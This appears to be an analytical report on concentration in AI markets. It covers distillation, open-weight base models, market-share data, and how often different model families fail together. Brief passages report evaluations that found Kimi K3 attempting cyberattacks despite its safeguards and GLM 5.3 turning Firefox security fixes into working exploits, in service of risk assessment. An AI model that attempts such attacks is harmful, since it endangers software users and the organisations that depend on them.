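In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considered three ways followers could make up for such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Leaders also invent and copy methods, so only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. If it went four times further, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold.

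Distillation works less well when the student model is much smaller than its teacher. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model that uses nearly as many parameters per token scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, which could be another reason benchmark scores overstate the quality of open models.

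In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the advisory, the companies used intermediaries to get around access restrictions, and distillation was the "core" of their strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind.

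Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear how much the followers gained from distillation. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, if anything, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design. The agencies describe millions of requests, but that number doesn't show how good K3 would have been without them.

If followers depend heavily on distillation, leaders can partly control how far behind the followers are. A leader could keep its best model for its own research or sell it only to selected customers. Followers would then have less to learn from, but the leader would give up sales.

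Followers must also keep publishing their models. Meta, long the best-known American developer of open models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its parameters. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, openness makes a developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer discloses also helps customers adapt a rival's. A developer that doesn't expect to keep its customers opens up fully and charges a high fee while it can. If customers learn enough from using the AI model to make them worth keeping, the developer becomes less open. Falling training costs may make catching up affordable, but a follower that then closes its model leaves customers with one more closed supplier.

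### Concentration among base models

Programmers often adapt an open model, called the base model, and publish the result. They might shrink it to fit on a laptop or train it on medical questions. These adapted versions make the base model more useful to others, which is a network effect from complements.

Alibaba's Qwen family has benefited most. In August 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, according to Constellation Research. Google came second with 82,506, and Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's. Programmers had added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January.

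Qwen's lead seems even larger in downloads, but the figures may not be comparable. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Downloads are also a poor measure of competition with GPT or Claude, because models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). On OpenRouter, where customers pay for answers, Qwen had only 1% to 10% of usage in 2025, while DeepSeek peaked at 20%.

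Qwen is clearly dominant among base models but not in paid use. This lead gives Alibaba less power than it would give a closed developer, because anyone can host Qwen and undercut Alibaba's price. But a fault in a Qwen base model could reach thousands of products with no visible connection to Alibaba.

### Inspection and recall

Publishing a model's weights makes the model much easier for outsiders to check. Researchers can study its internal workings, repeat a test on the same version years later, or retrain it to learn what a hostile user could make it do. With a closed model, they depend on the access the developer allows.

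Checks on an open-weight model matter most before its weights are released, because the developer can't undo the release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They found that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot could still have delayed the release then, but a week later copies might have spread around the world.

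The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, block a malicious user or withdraw the model. If the model is open, its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Hosts may switch to it quickly, which protects customers who use the model through them. Adapted versions take longer to fix because each needs its own repair. Even if the makers of 95% of Qwen's derivatives fixed a fault, more than 7,500 faulty ones would remain. And anyone who wants to exploit the fault, or has removed the model's guardrails, can keep the old copy.

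In October 2026, Epoch AI gave an example of a danger of open-weight models. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can deliver updates faster, but nobody can withdraw GLM 5.3 because its weights are public.

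Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some warning. Once a closed model can carry out an attack, software companies have perhaps six months to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same. They get less warning if the leading developers keep their most capable models and the test results to themselves.

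## What market shares show so far

OpenAI had most of the market in early 2023. Nearly four years later it has strong competition almost everywhere, but spending has become more concentrated in one part of the market. Market shares alone can't show whether that part is tipping, because a supplier can also win a large share by having the best model at the time.

### How to tell tipping from a quality lead

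Market shares can distinguish tipping from a quality lead once rivals catch up. Suppose that in the two-supplier model, A has 60% of users because its product is better, and B then releases one that is just as good. A's share falls back to half if the network effect is too weak to tip the market, but keeps rising if the effect is strong enough.

A share that keeps rising after rivals have caught up is therefore a sign of tipping, but a slow decline is not, because habit can cause it. Even without a network effect, if only a tenth of customers reconsidered each month, A would still have 55% of the market six months after losing its quality lead.

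The test is harder to apply to real companies. Customers may take months to respond to a better model, so a leader's share can keep rising for a while after its advantage has gone. Price cuts and bundling can also raise the leader's share. And developers release new models so often that rivals' models may never be equally good for long. Still, a year of gains in share against equally good models at similar prices would be hard to explain without some self-reinforcing process.

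### Consumer chatbots

ChatGPT's very large early lead has shrunk. The Decoder's *ChatGPT continues to dominate the AI market* reports estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites fell from 87.1% to 73.8% in a year. Similarweb's later *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts the share at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. Over those eleven months, Gemini rose from under 9% to 27–28% and Claude from about 2% to nearly 9%. The concentration of web visits, as measured by the HHI, fell from roughly 5,900 to 3,700 over the same period.

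ChatGPT's visits stayed about level during this period while the market grew. With its visits level, a 43% increase in total visits is enough to reduce its share from 76% to 53%.

Other measures give very different shares. Digital Today (2026) reports estimates of monthly users from Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that combines app sessions and website visits for six chatbots. TechRadar (2026) reports Statcounter's count of clicks from chatbots to other websites. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports which chatbots US adults say they ever use.

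| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | May 2026 | 53% | 27–28% | 9% | Apps, and AI built into other products |
| Monthly users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | How often each person uses the chatbot |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | Copilot and Meta AI |
| Clicks to other websites | April 2026 | 76.9% | 9% | – | Conversations that end without a click |
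| US adults who ever use it | February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | How often they use it, and people outside the US |

The share of monthly users understates ChatGPT's position because it counts anyone who uses two chatbots as two users. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 40 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 71%, although nobody has left. Sensor Tower's shares have this problem. They are calculated from the sum of every chatbot's users, about 2.4 billion, which must include many people more than once. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users are 46.4% of that total.

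Session counts give more weight to frequent users. Dividing ChatGPT's 61 billion sessions in September by its 1.1 billion users gives about 56 sessions per user, and the same calculation for Gemini gives fewer than 12. The comparison is rough because the user numbers come from a different firm and are four months older, but it suggests that many people use Gemini occasionally, as a second chatbot. The gap in time spent may be smaller. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI, ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini users about 11.

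None of these sources is fully reliable. Similarweb estimates traffic partly from a panel of internet users whose browsing it tracks, and OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), which uses Similarweb's data, warns that the panel may be biased. Web visits also leave out mobile apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* (2026), which explains the method behind the session counts, estimates that apps account for 83% of use. But Graphite, a marketing agency, could check only the web data against real traffic, and its chief executive discloses a financial interest in AI being large.

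App estimates can also differ widely. Apptopia's data, reported by Fortune (2026), gave Grok 15.2% of the app market in January 2026, while Sensor Tower had it below 5% in May. A trend is only meaningful within one firm's series. For example, Alphabet's chief executive said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Compared with Sensor Tower's 662 million in May, that would be an increase of about half in five months. But *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) puts the increase at 350 million over a year, so Alphabet's own count was already about 650 million in autumn 2025.

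Until May 2026, the leader lost share among consumers as rivals improved, the opposite of what tipping predicts. Gemini's surge in December 2025 probably came from its new Gemini 3 model and especially from a better image generator, according to The Decoder. Distribution also contributed, since Google can send people to Gemini from Android phones and its search engine. Gemini later lost part of that gain, going from about 30% of web visits in the spring (The Decoder, 2026) to an estimated 25.6% in August (Similarweb).

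ChatGPT has since recovered a little. Its share of web visits rose from 52.7% in May to 55.5% in August, and Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives 56.4% for October. Its total sessions also began growing again in July, after a year of little change. If its share kept rising through 2027 while Gemini and Claude stayed about as good, that would be a sign of tipping. So far the gain is less than four points, which one popular release could explain, and ChatGPT's share is still about 20 points below its mid-2025 level.

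ChatGPT's 81% share of sessions probably comes more from habit than from a network effect. Graphite's estimate was 89% in late 2025, so this share has been falling too, although the later count includes one more chatbot. Similarweb's analysts note that ChatGPT has held its share better in its app than on its website. People can try a rival on the web without installing anything, so even the small effort of installing an app may discourage switching.

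Claude's users may be forming similar habits. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website now stay for six months, up from 25%. Better retention doesn't make Claude more attractive to people who have never used it.

### Businesses that pay for AI

Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in May 2026, when 41% paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). By July the figures were almost 44% and about 40%. In August, Kitson reported that OpenAI was catching up, as did Chang (2026) in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*. But by Kharazian's figures, Anthropic was at 44.8% and OpenAI at 40.6% in October, about the same gap as in July.

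The sample covers more than 70,000 US organisations, many of them technology companies. It misses foreign businesses and large corporations that use other expense systems. It may also miss a business that gets Gemini with its Google office software or buys Claude through a cloud provider, because the payment goes to another company or isn't listed separately.

Many businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so these percentages aren't market shares, and it would be a mistake to calculate an HHI from them. Both percentages rose between May and October. Of the businesses that paid for any AI in October, 79% paid Anthropic and 71% paid OpenAI. If the market were tipping towards Anthropic, OpenAI would eventually lose customers, and there is no sign of that yet. Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from about three percentage points between May and July to about one between July and October.

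Newcomers can still win customers. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, went from 4.1% of Ramp's businesses in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, starting with a strong coding product, and expects a three-way race. One good month is weak evidence for that, and some of the new customers may only be trying Grok out. But in a market that had already tipped, a third supplier would not normally grow by half in a month.

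In October, Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI among the businesses that use Ramp, but those businesses increased their spending on OpenAI's models by 2.1% and on Anthropic's by only 0.5%. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore largely about programming, and could turn out differently in other kinds of work. Customer service teams' share of assigned spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects these teams to prefer fast, cheap models to the most capable ones.

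### Enterprise spending on APIs

The best evidence for tipping comes from what companies spend on API access. Menlo Ventures estimates each developer's share:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Others | 12% | 5% |
| HHI | about 2,800 | about 4,100 |

The three named companies contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 to the HHI for 2025 and 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 for 2026. The other companies can add at most 144 in 2025 and 25 in 2026. The market went from being about as concentrated as one with 3.6 equal-sized firms to about as concentrated as one with 2.4.

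Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe Anthropic is winning. The companies it knows best may also be unusually keen on Claude. Ramp's data also show Anthropic ahead, but by much less, with 1.1 times as many paying businesses as OpenAI compared with 1.8 times the spending in Menlo's figures. Both could be right, because a few very large customers provide most of the revenue and may prefer Claude. Menlo's API shares also cover only part of what businesses spend. They exclude the AI companies' own coding agents, which Menlo counts as applications and whose sales grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

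The HHI rose mainly because Google and smaller suppliers lost share to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and much less because Anthropic pulled further ahead of OpenAI. Of the spending that went to the two companies, Anthropic received 60% in 2025 and 64% in 2026. If they had split their combined share evenly in both years, the HHI would still have risen by about 1,100 points, more than four-fifths of the actual increase.

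Google's sales probably didn't fall, even though its share dropped from 21% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. If API spending grew 5.4-fold, like business spending on AI as a whole, Google's 2026 share was worth more than twice its 2025 share. Google's report that its API traffic rose 40% in three months would also be consistent with rising sales and a falling share. At that rate, traffic would grow 3.8-fold in a year, which is still slower than a market growing 5.4-fold.

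A quality lead could explain Anthropic's rise without any network effect. Menlo thinks that "money follows capability", and dates the boom in agents to Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the two-supplier model, a quality lead of 0.39 produces a 60–40 split and a lead of 0.57 a 64–36 split, so Anthropic would have needed only a slightly larger lead over OpenAI in 2026 than in 2025.

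Enterprise API spending therefore meets half of the test for tipping. The leader's share rose sharply, but two annual figures can't show whether it kept rising after rivals caught up. The next year should be more informative. Rijo reports that by October 2026 Google's Carbon model topped one AI index. If Carbon is as good as Anthropic's models at companies' actual work and costs no more, Google should win back a good part of the share it lost. If Google stays near 9% and Anthropic moves well past 55%, a network effect or lock-in becomes much more likely.

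### A study that found falling concentration

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI model prices, seems to show the opposite. In its figures, the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sources cover different periods. Du's HHI fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third, so more than nine-tenths of the fall had happened by early 2025. The study stops in early 2026, well before the end of Menlo's period. Competition could have broken up OpenAI's early dominance, as Du found, and companies could then have concentrated their spending again.

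The two also measure different things. Menlo estimates what businesses spend. Du had no transaction data and estimated market shares from indirect evidence, which could overstate cheap models' share of suppliers' revenue. Menlo's figures imply that a unit of usage costs 18% as much from an open model as from a closed one. At that price, if DeepSeek's 13% were a share of usage, its share of spending would be only about 2.6%.

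Despite Menlo's stake in Anthropic, its figures are more useful for finding out which supplier earns the most from businesses. Du's long series better shows that an early lead didn't last. But Du's description of the market as "self-correcting", which would make antitrust action less urgent, is too optimistic. In Du's own series, the correction had almost stopped. The study's final HHI counts as only moderately concentrated under the old 2,500 threshold for a highly concentrated market, which US competition authorities lowered to 1,800 in 2023.

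### Routing services

OpenRouter's data record what programmers use and pay for. In September 2026, OpenRouter's customers began spending more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, although Anthropic was still ahead in Ramp's customer numbers and in Menlo's estimates of API spending.

Most of the market doesn't appear in these data. Menlo reports that agents on OpenRouter process 130.9 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) a week, which is 80% of the service's traffic. OpenRouter's total for all developers' models is therefore about 164 trillion tokens a week. Google's API alone handles nearly 32 billion a minute, or about 320 trillion a week. Large companies that buy directly from a developer are mostly missing.

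OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed to make switching easy. Their spending should respond quickly to a better or cheaper model, so OpenRouter is a good place to look for early signs of a change in quality, but a poor guide to how fast a bank or a hospital would switch models. A few customers with busy agents can also shift the shares a lot, because agents account for so much of the traffic.

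Leads on OpenRouter have been temporary so far. Open-weight models nearly doubled their share of usage in 2025 but lost the gain within months, and Anthropic's lead in spending ended in September. Switching costs are so low that a leader would mainly need a strong network effect to stay ahead. The changes of leader suggest that any network effect among models is weak, at least for programmers who buy model output directly.

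## Whether different models fail together

If one model family took over the market, its failures would reach nearly everyone at once. How much worse that would be than today's divided market depends on how often rival families already fail at the same time.

### How concentration changes the risk

Suppose a tax law changes and millions of people ask AI models about it in the same week. Each model family has a probability *p* of getting the answer wrong, and a family that gets it wrong misleads all its users. On average, a fraction *p* of users get a wrong answer, whatever the market shares are. If *p* is 1%, a single family serving everyone has a 1% chance of misleading all users, while five families with equal market shares mislead 1% of users on average.

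The pattern of failures is very different, though. If the five families fail independently, at least one fails in 4.9% of such weeks, but all five fail together in only one in 10 billion. A single family fails in fewer than 4.9% of them, but each failure is total.

The variance of the share of users affected captures this difference. A family with market share *sᵢ* contributes *sᵢ*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Each pair of families adds 2*sᵢsⱼrp*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their failures. The squared shares add up to the HHI, written here as a fraction *H*. The shares themselves add up to 1, so the terms 2*sᵢsⱼ* add up to 1 − *H*. The variance is therefore

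*p*(1 − *p*)[*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)].

*H* was about 0.21 in Du's figures for early 2026. With independent failures across families (*r* = 0), the bracket would rise from 0.21 to 1 if one family took the whole market, so the variance would grow 4.8-fold. With *r* at 0.78, the bracket starts at 0.83, so the variance would grow only 1.2-fold.

Higher variance is not harmful by itself if each failure does a fixed amount of damage to one user. It matters when users back each other up. A hospital whose AI system fails can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital uses the same system.

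### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of results, Helm (71 models answering 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models answering 12,032 harder questions). On Helm, the two models gave the same answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

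Two models from the same company agreed on their errors slightly more often than two from different companies, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

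These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time, so they can't go into the variance formula. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured error correlation directly by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The average was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

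That conclusion is too strong, because this way of measuring errors produces high correlations almost automatically. If two forecasters tossed separate coins to choose between 30% and 70% on every question, and half the answers turned out to be yes, their errors would correlate at 0.86, since the same outcome goes into both errors. Yet knowing that one forecaster was on the wrong side of 50% wouldn't help you predict whether the other was. Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a different study, which may have measured errors differently. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

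Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made a more suitable measurement on newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with a known correct choice, so each model was either right or wrong, as the formula requires. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. With three Gemini models included, the average correlation between models from different developers was 0.42.

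A correlation of 0.56 makes a second model a much weaker backup. If both models are wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the second model is right in 92% of the cases that the first gets wrong. At a correlation of 0.56, it is right in only about 40% of them.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this correlation, because accurate models are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and each model independently makes a real mistake in another 4% of cases. The models would then score about 92%, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect, but they tested weaker open-weight models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

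The true correlation between leading models is therefore uncertain, and it probably varies by task. For several possible correlations, the table gives the effect of one model family taking over a market with *H* = 0.21. The last column gives the improvement in reliability that would cancel the increase in variance, assuming failures are rare.

| Correlation between families | Source of the value | Growth in variance | How much less often the dominant family must fail to cancel it |
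|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent failures | 4.8-fold | 79% |
| 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues, all developers | 1.8-fold | 46% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.5-fold | 35% |
| 0.78 | Spiro, probably too high | 1.2-fold | 17% |

Even at 0.42, the market already has more than half the variance it would have with a single family.

### One family or one model

The formula treats each family as a single model, but at any time some of Anthropic's customers use a small Claude model and others a large one. Let *M* be the concentration index calculated for individual models, and *w* the correlation between different models in the same family. The bracket then becomes

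*M* + *w*(*H* − *M*) + *r*(1 − *H*).

If *w* equals *r*, *H* cancels out and only *M* matters. The two may be nearly equal for ordinary mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 among the three Gemini models, slightly below the 0.42 between models from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' errors correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other models.

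By this measure, a market split among many different Gemini models would have about as many simultaneous mistakes as one split among developers. Three Gemini models are too few to be sure, and Kim and colleagues found a small effect of sharing a company. But for wrong answers, everyone using the same model seems riskier than everyone using the same family.

### The choice of baseline

Hard questions can make models fail together even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, and each model gets a hard question wrong half the time, independently of other models, but never misses an easy one. Each model is then wrong on 5% of all questions, and two models are both wrong on 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors is 0.47.

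In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim that models are too similar depends on what the researcher considers normal. They re-examined data from a 2025 study that Garg also worked on. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same set of answers. Once they allowed for question difficulty, the correlations between models shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

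The estimates also depend on which models a researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models didn't seem correlated at all, because the method treats a question that every model misses as a hard question. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared as they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. The method can therefore miss similarity when all the models in a sample are very alike. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

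Kim and colleagues' baseline has a related weakness, because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely. If a question has three wrong answers and one of them accounts for 75% of mistakes, two independent models that both err will agree 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the average on Helm.

These objections don't explain all of the similarity. In the HuggingFace data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that differed in who built them and how, but not in which subjects they were good at. They conclude that these models share some errors because of their common origins. They leave the question open for Helm, whose models may be too alike for the method to work.

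Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, allowing for the fact that some wrong answers are more common than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong models would agree by chance on each question. On a scale where 0 is that chance level and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged about 0.14 across ten benchmarks. It was 0.17 for pairs whose ordinary writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. A company choosing a backup model could therefore somewhat reduce shared errors by picking one whose writing is structured differently from that of its main model.

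The choice of baseline matters a great deal for deciding why models fail together and whether developers could prevent it, but much less for the variance formula, which uses the total correlation regardless of its cause. In the example with hard questions, people who use two different models still get wrong answers together ten times as often as they would if difficulty didn't vary. The questions would be just as hard whether one model family dominated or a dozen competed.

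### How a more accurate shared system can lower total welfare

Concentration can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

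A simplified example shows what can go wrong. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. A human evaluator recognises the outstanding one 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. An evaluator or algorithm that doesn't recognise her puts her near the bottom of the list. Each firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
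|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 56% |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 36% | 42% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring her. Each would have had a 42% chance if both had kept their own evaluators, because the second evaluator sometimes notices her when the first has missed her, while checking the algorithm's list a second time never helps. It would be best for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, which gives a 92% chance that one of them hires her.

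Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the losses in their examples are small. In one, total welfare is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In a standard model with a different kind of ranking error, sharing has no effect. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the hiring example, both firms gain once it identifies the outstanding applicant more than 84% of the time.

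Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. When firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to order two applicants correctly than incorrectly. The authors call this result reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half the possible value.

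Unlike the human evaluators in the example, different AI models are not independent. If two separate evaluators' mistakes have a correlation of *r*, the chance that at least one of them recognises the outstanding applicant is 0.84 − 0.24*r*. This is below the shared algorithm's 80% when *r* is above 0.17, and falls to 74% when *r* is 0.42. In this example, firms lose useful independence when they replace their own evaluators with AI. Moving from several similar models to one more accurate model could improve their hiring.

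### Rejection by every employer

Applicants have more at stake than the firms do. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject one qualified applicant in a thousand. If they use the same system, all three reject one in ten. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference.

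*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization and measures it by dividing the actual share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example with three employers, the ratio is 100 when they share a system.

They tested whether sharing parts of AI systems raises this ratio. In one set of experiments, they trained models on census or credit records to predict several things about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although both were almost equally accurate. The effect was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only group averages could miss people whom every system rejects.

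Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, systems built on the same general-purpose model failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Among the systems that shared a model, those that left it unchanged and added only a simple final step had more failures in common than those that fully retrained it. Customers of a dominant family might therefore avoid some shared failures by adapting the model in different ways. But many companies change only the instructions they give a model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The experiments used much smaller models than today's, so they are weak evidence about GPT or Claude.

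Missing data can make every model fail the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified people who don't appear in the training data. Retraining on the same data can't help, because nothing in it distinguishes the group. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people leaves it out 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Developers who all collect text from the same public websites may well share such gaps, which competition between them wouldn't fill.

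Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs, 20 language models and up to 20 firms. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews from 20 firms. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter of applicants and 75% would get none.

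When the firms used different models from one company, exclusion was only somewhat higher than when they chose from all 20 models. This again suggests that it is a much bigger problem when many firms use the same model than when they use different models from the same family. Some exclusion is reasonable, because some applicants don't suit the job.

Sharing a model benefited some applicants. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. When all firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they preferred, because those at the top of the list received many offers and could take the one they liked best before the other firms moved down the list. People who sent many applications also had less of an advantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to be hired when all firms used the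 same model, but seven times as likely when the firms' rankings were random. However, firms did worst at hiring the best-qualified people when they shared one randomly chosen model, and best when each used a different company's latest model.

Different models can also fail the same people without making factual errors. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests that expressed different values. They then gave the same requests to 21 models. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Someone who wants religious comfort after a death, for example, may get much the same secular answer from every chatbot unless they ask for something else.

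### Outages and faulty updates

Some failures affect only one developer. A faulty update to GPT doesn't break Claude, and customers could still use GPT and Gemini when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. For failures like these, the correlation between families is probably close to zero, unless the developers share a cloud provider. Within a family it can be close to 1, because an outage at one developer may stop all its models. Dominance therefore adds much more to the risk of a simultaneous outage than to the risk of simultaneous wrong answers.

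Computer security experts have worried about this for decades. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows made computers everywhere vulnerable to the same attack. They compared it to planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Several of Microsoft's competitors belonged to the trade association that published the report, but the warning was reasonable, since worms that exploited flaws in Windows had spread around the world that summer.

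The clearest recent example is an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Apple and Linux computers didn't crash, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers did, which disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries.

The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. That share was a poor guide to the damage because CrowdStrike's customers included so many large organisations that other people depend on. Similarly, an AI model family with 20% of all users could be used by most of a country's hospitals. The concentration index for hospitals would then matter much more than the one for the whole market.

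Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that models trained on the same stronger model's output tend to share weaknesses that one attack can exploit. So attacks fall somewhere between wrong answers and outages in how likely different models are to fail together.

### Repairing every user's model at once

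A single supplier can also repair everyone's model at once. Suppose five developers' models all have the same flaw, and the developers take 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 days to fix it. If each has an equal share of users, the average user lives with the flaw for about 13 days. If everyone used the fastest developer's model, the average would be one day. Fast repair lowers the expected harm as well as its variance, so it could outweigh the effect of clustering. But if everyone used the slowest developer's model, the average would rise to 30 days.

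A large supplier may also notice rare faults sooner. A fault that affects one request in 10 million occurs about ten times a day in a service that handles 100 million daily requests, and twice a day in one that handles 20 million. This helps only if users recognise the fault and report it. They would easily notice an answer in the wrong language, but might never notice slightly bad medical advice, especially if they have no rival model to compare it with.

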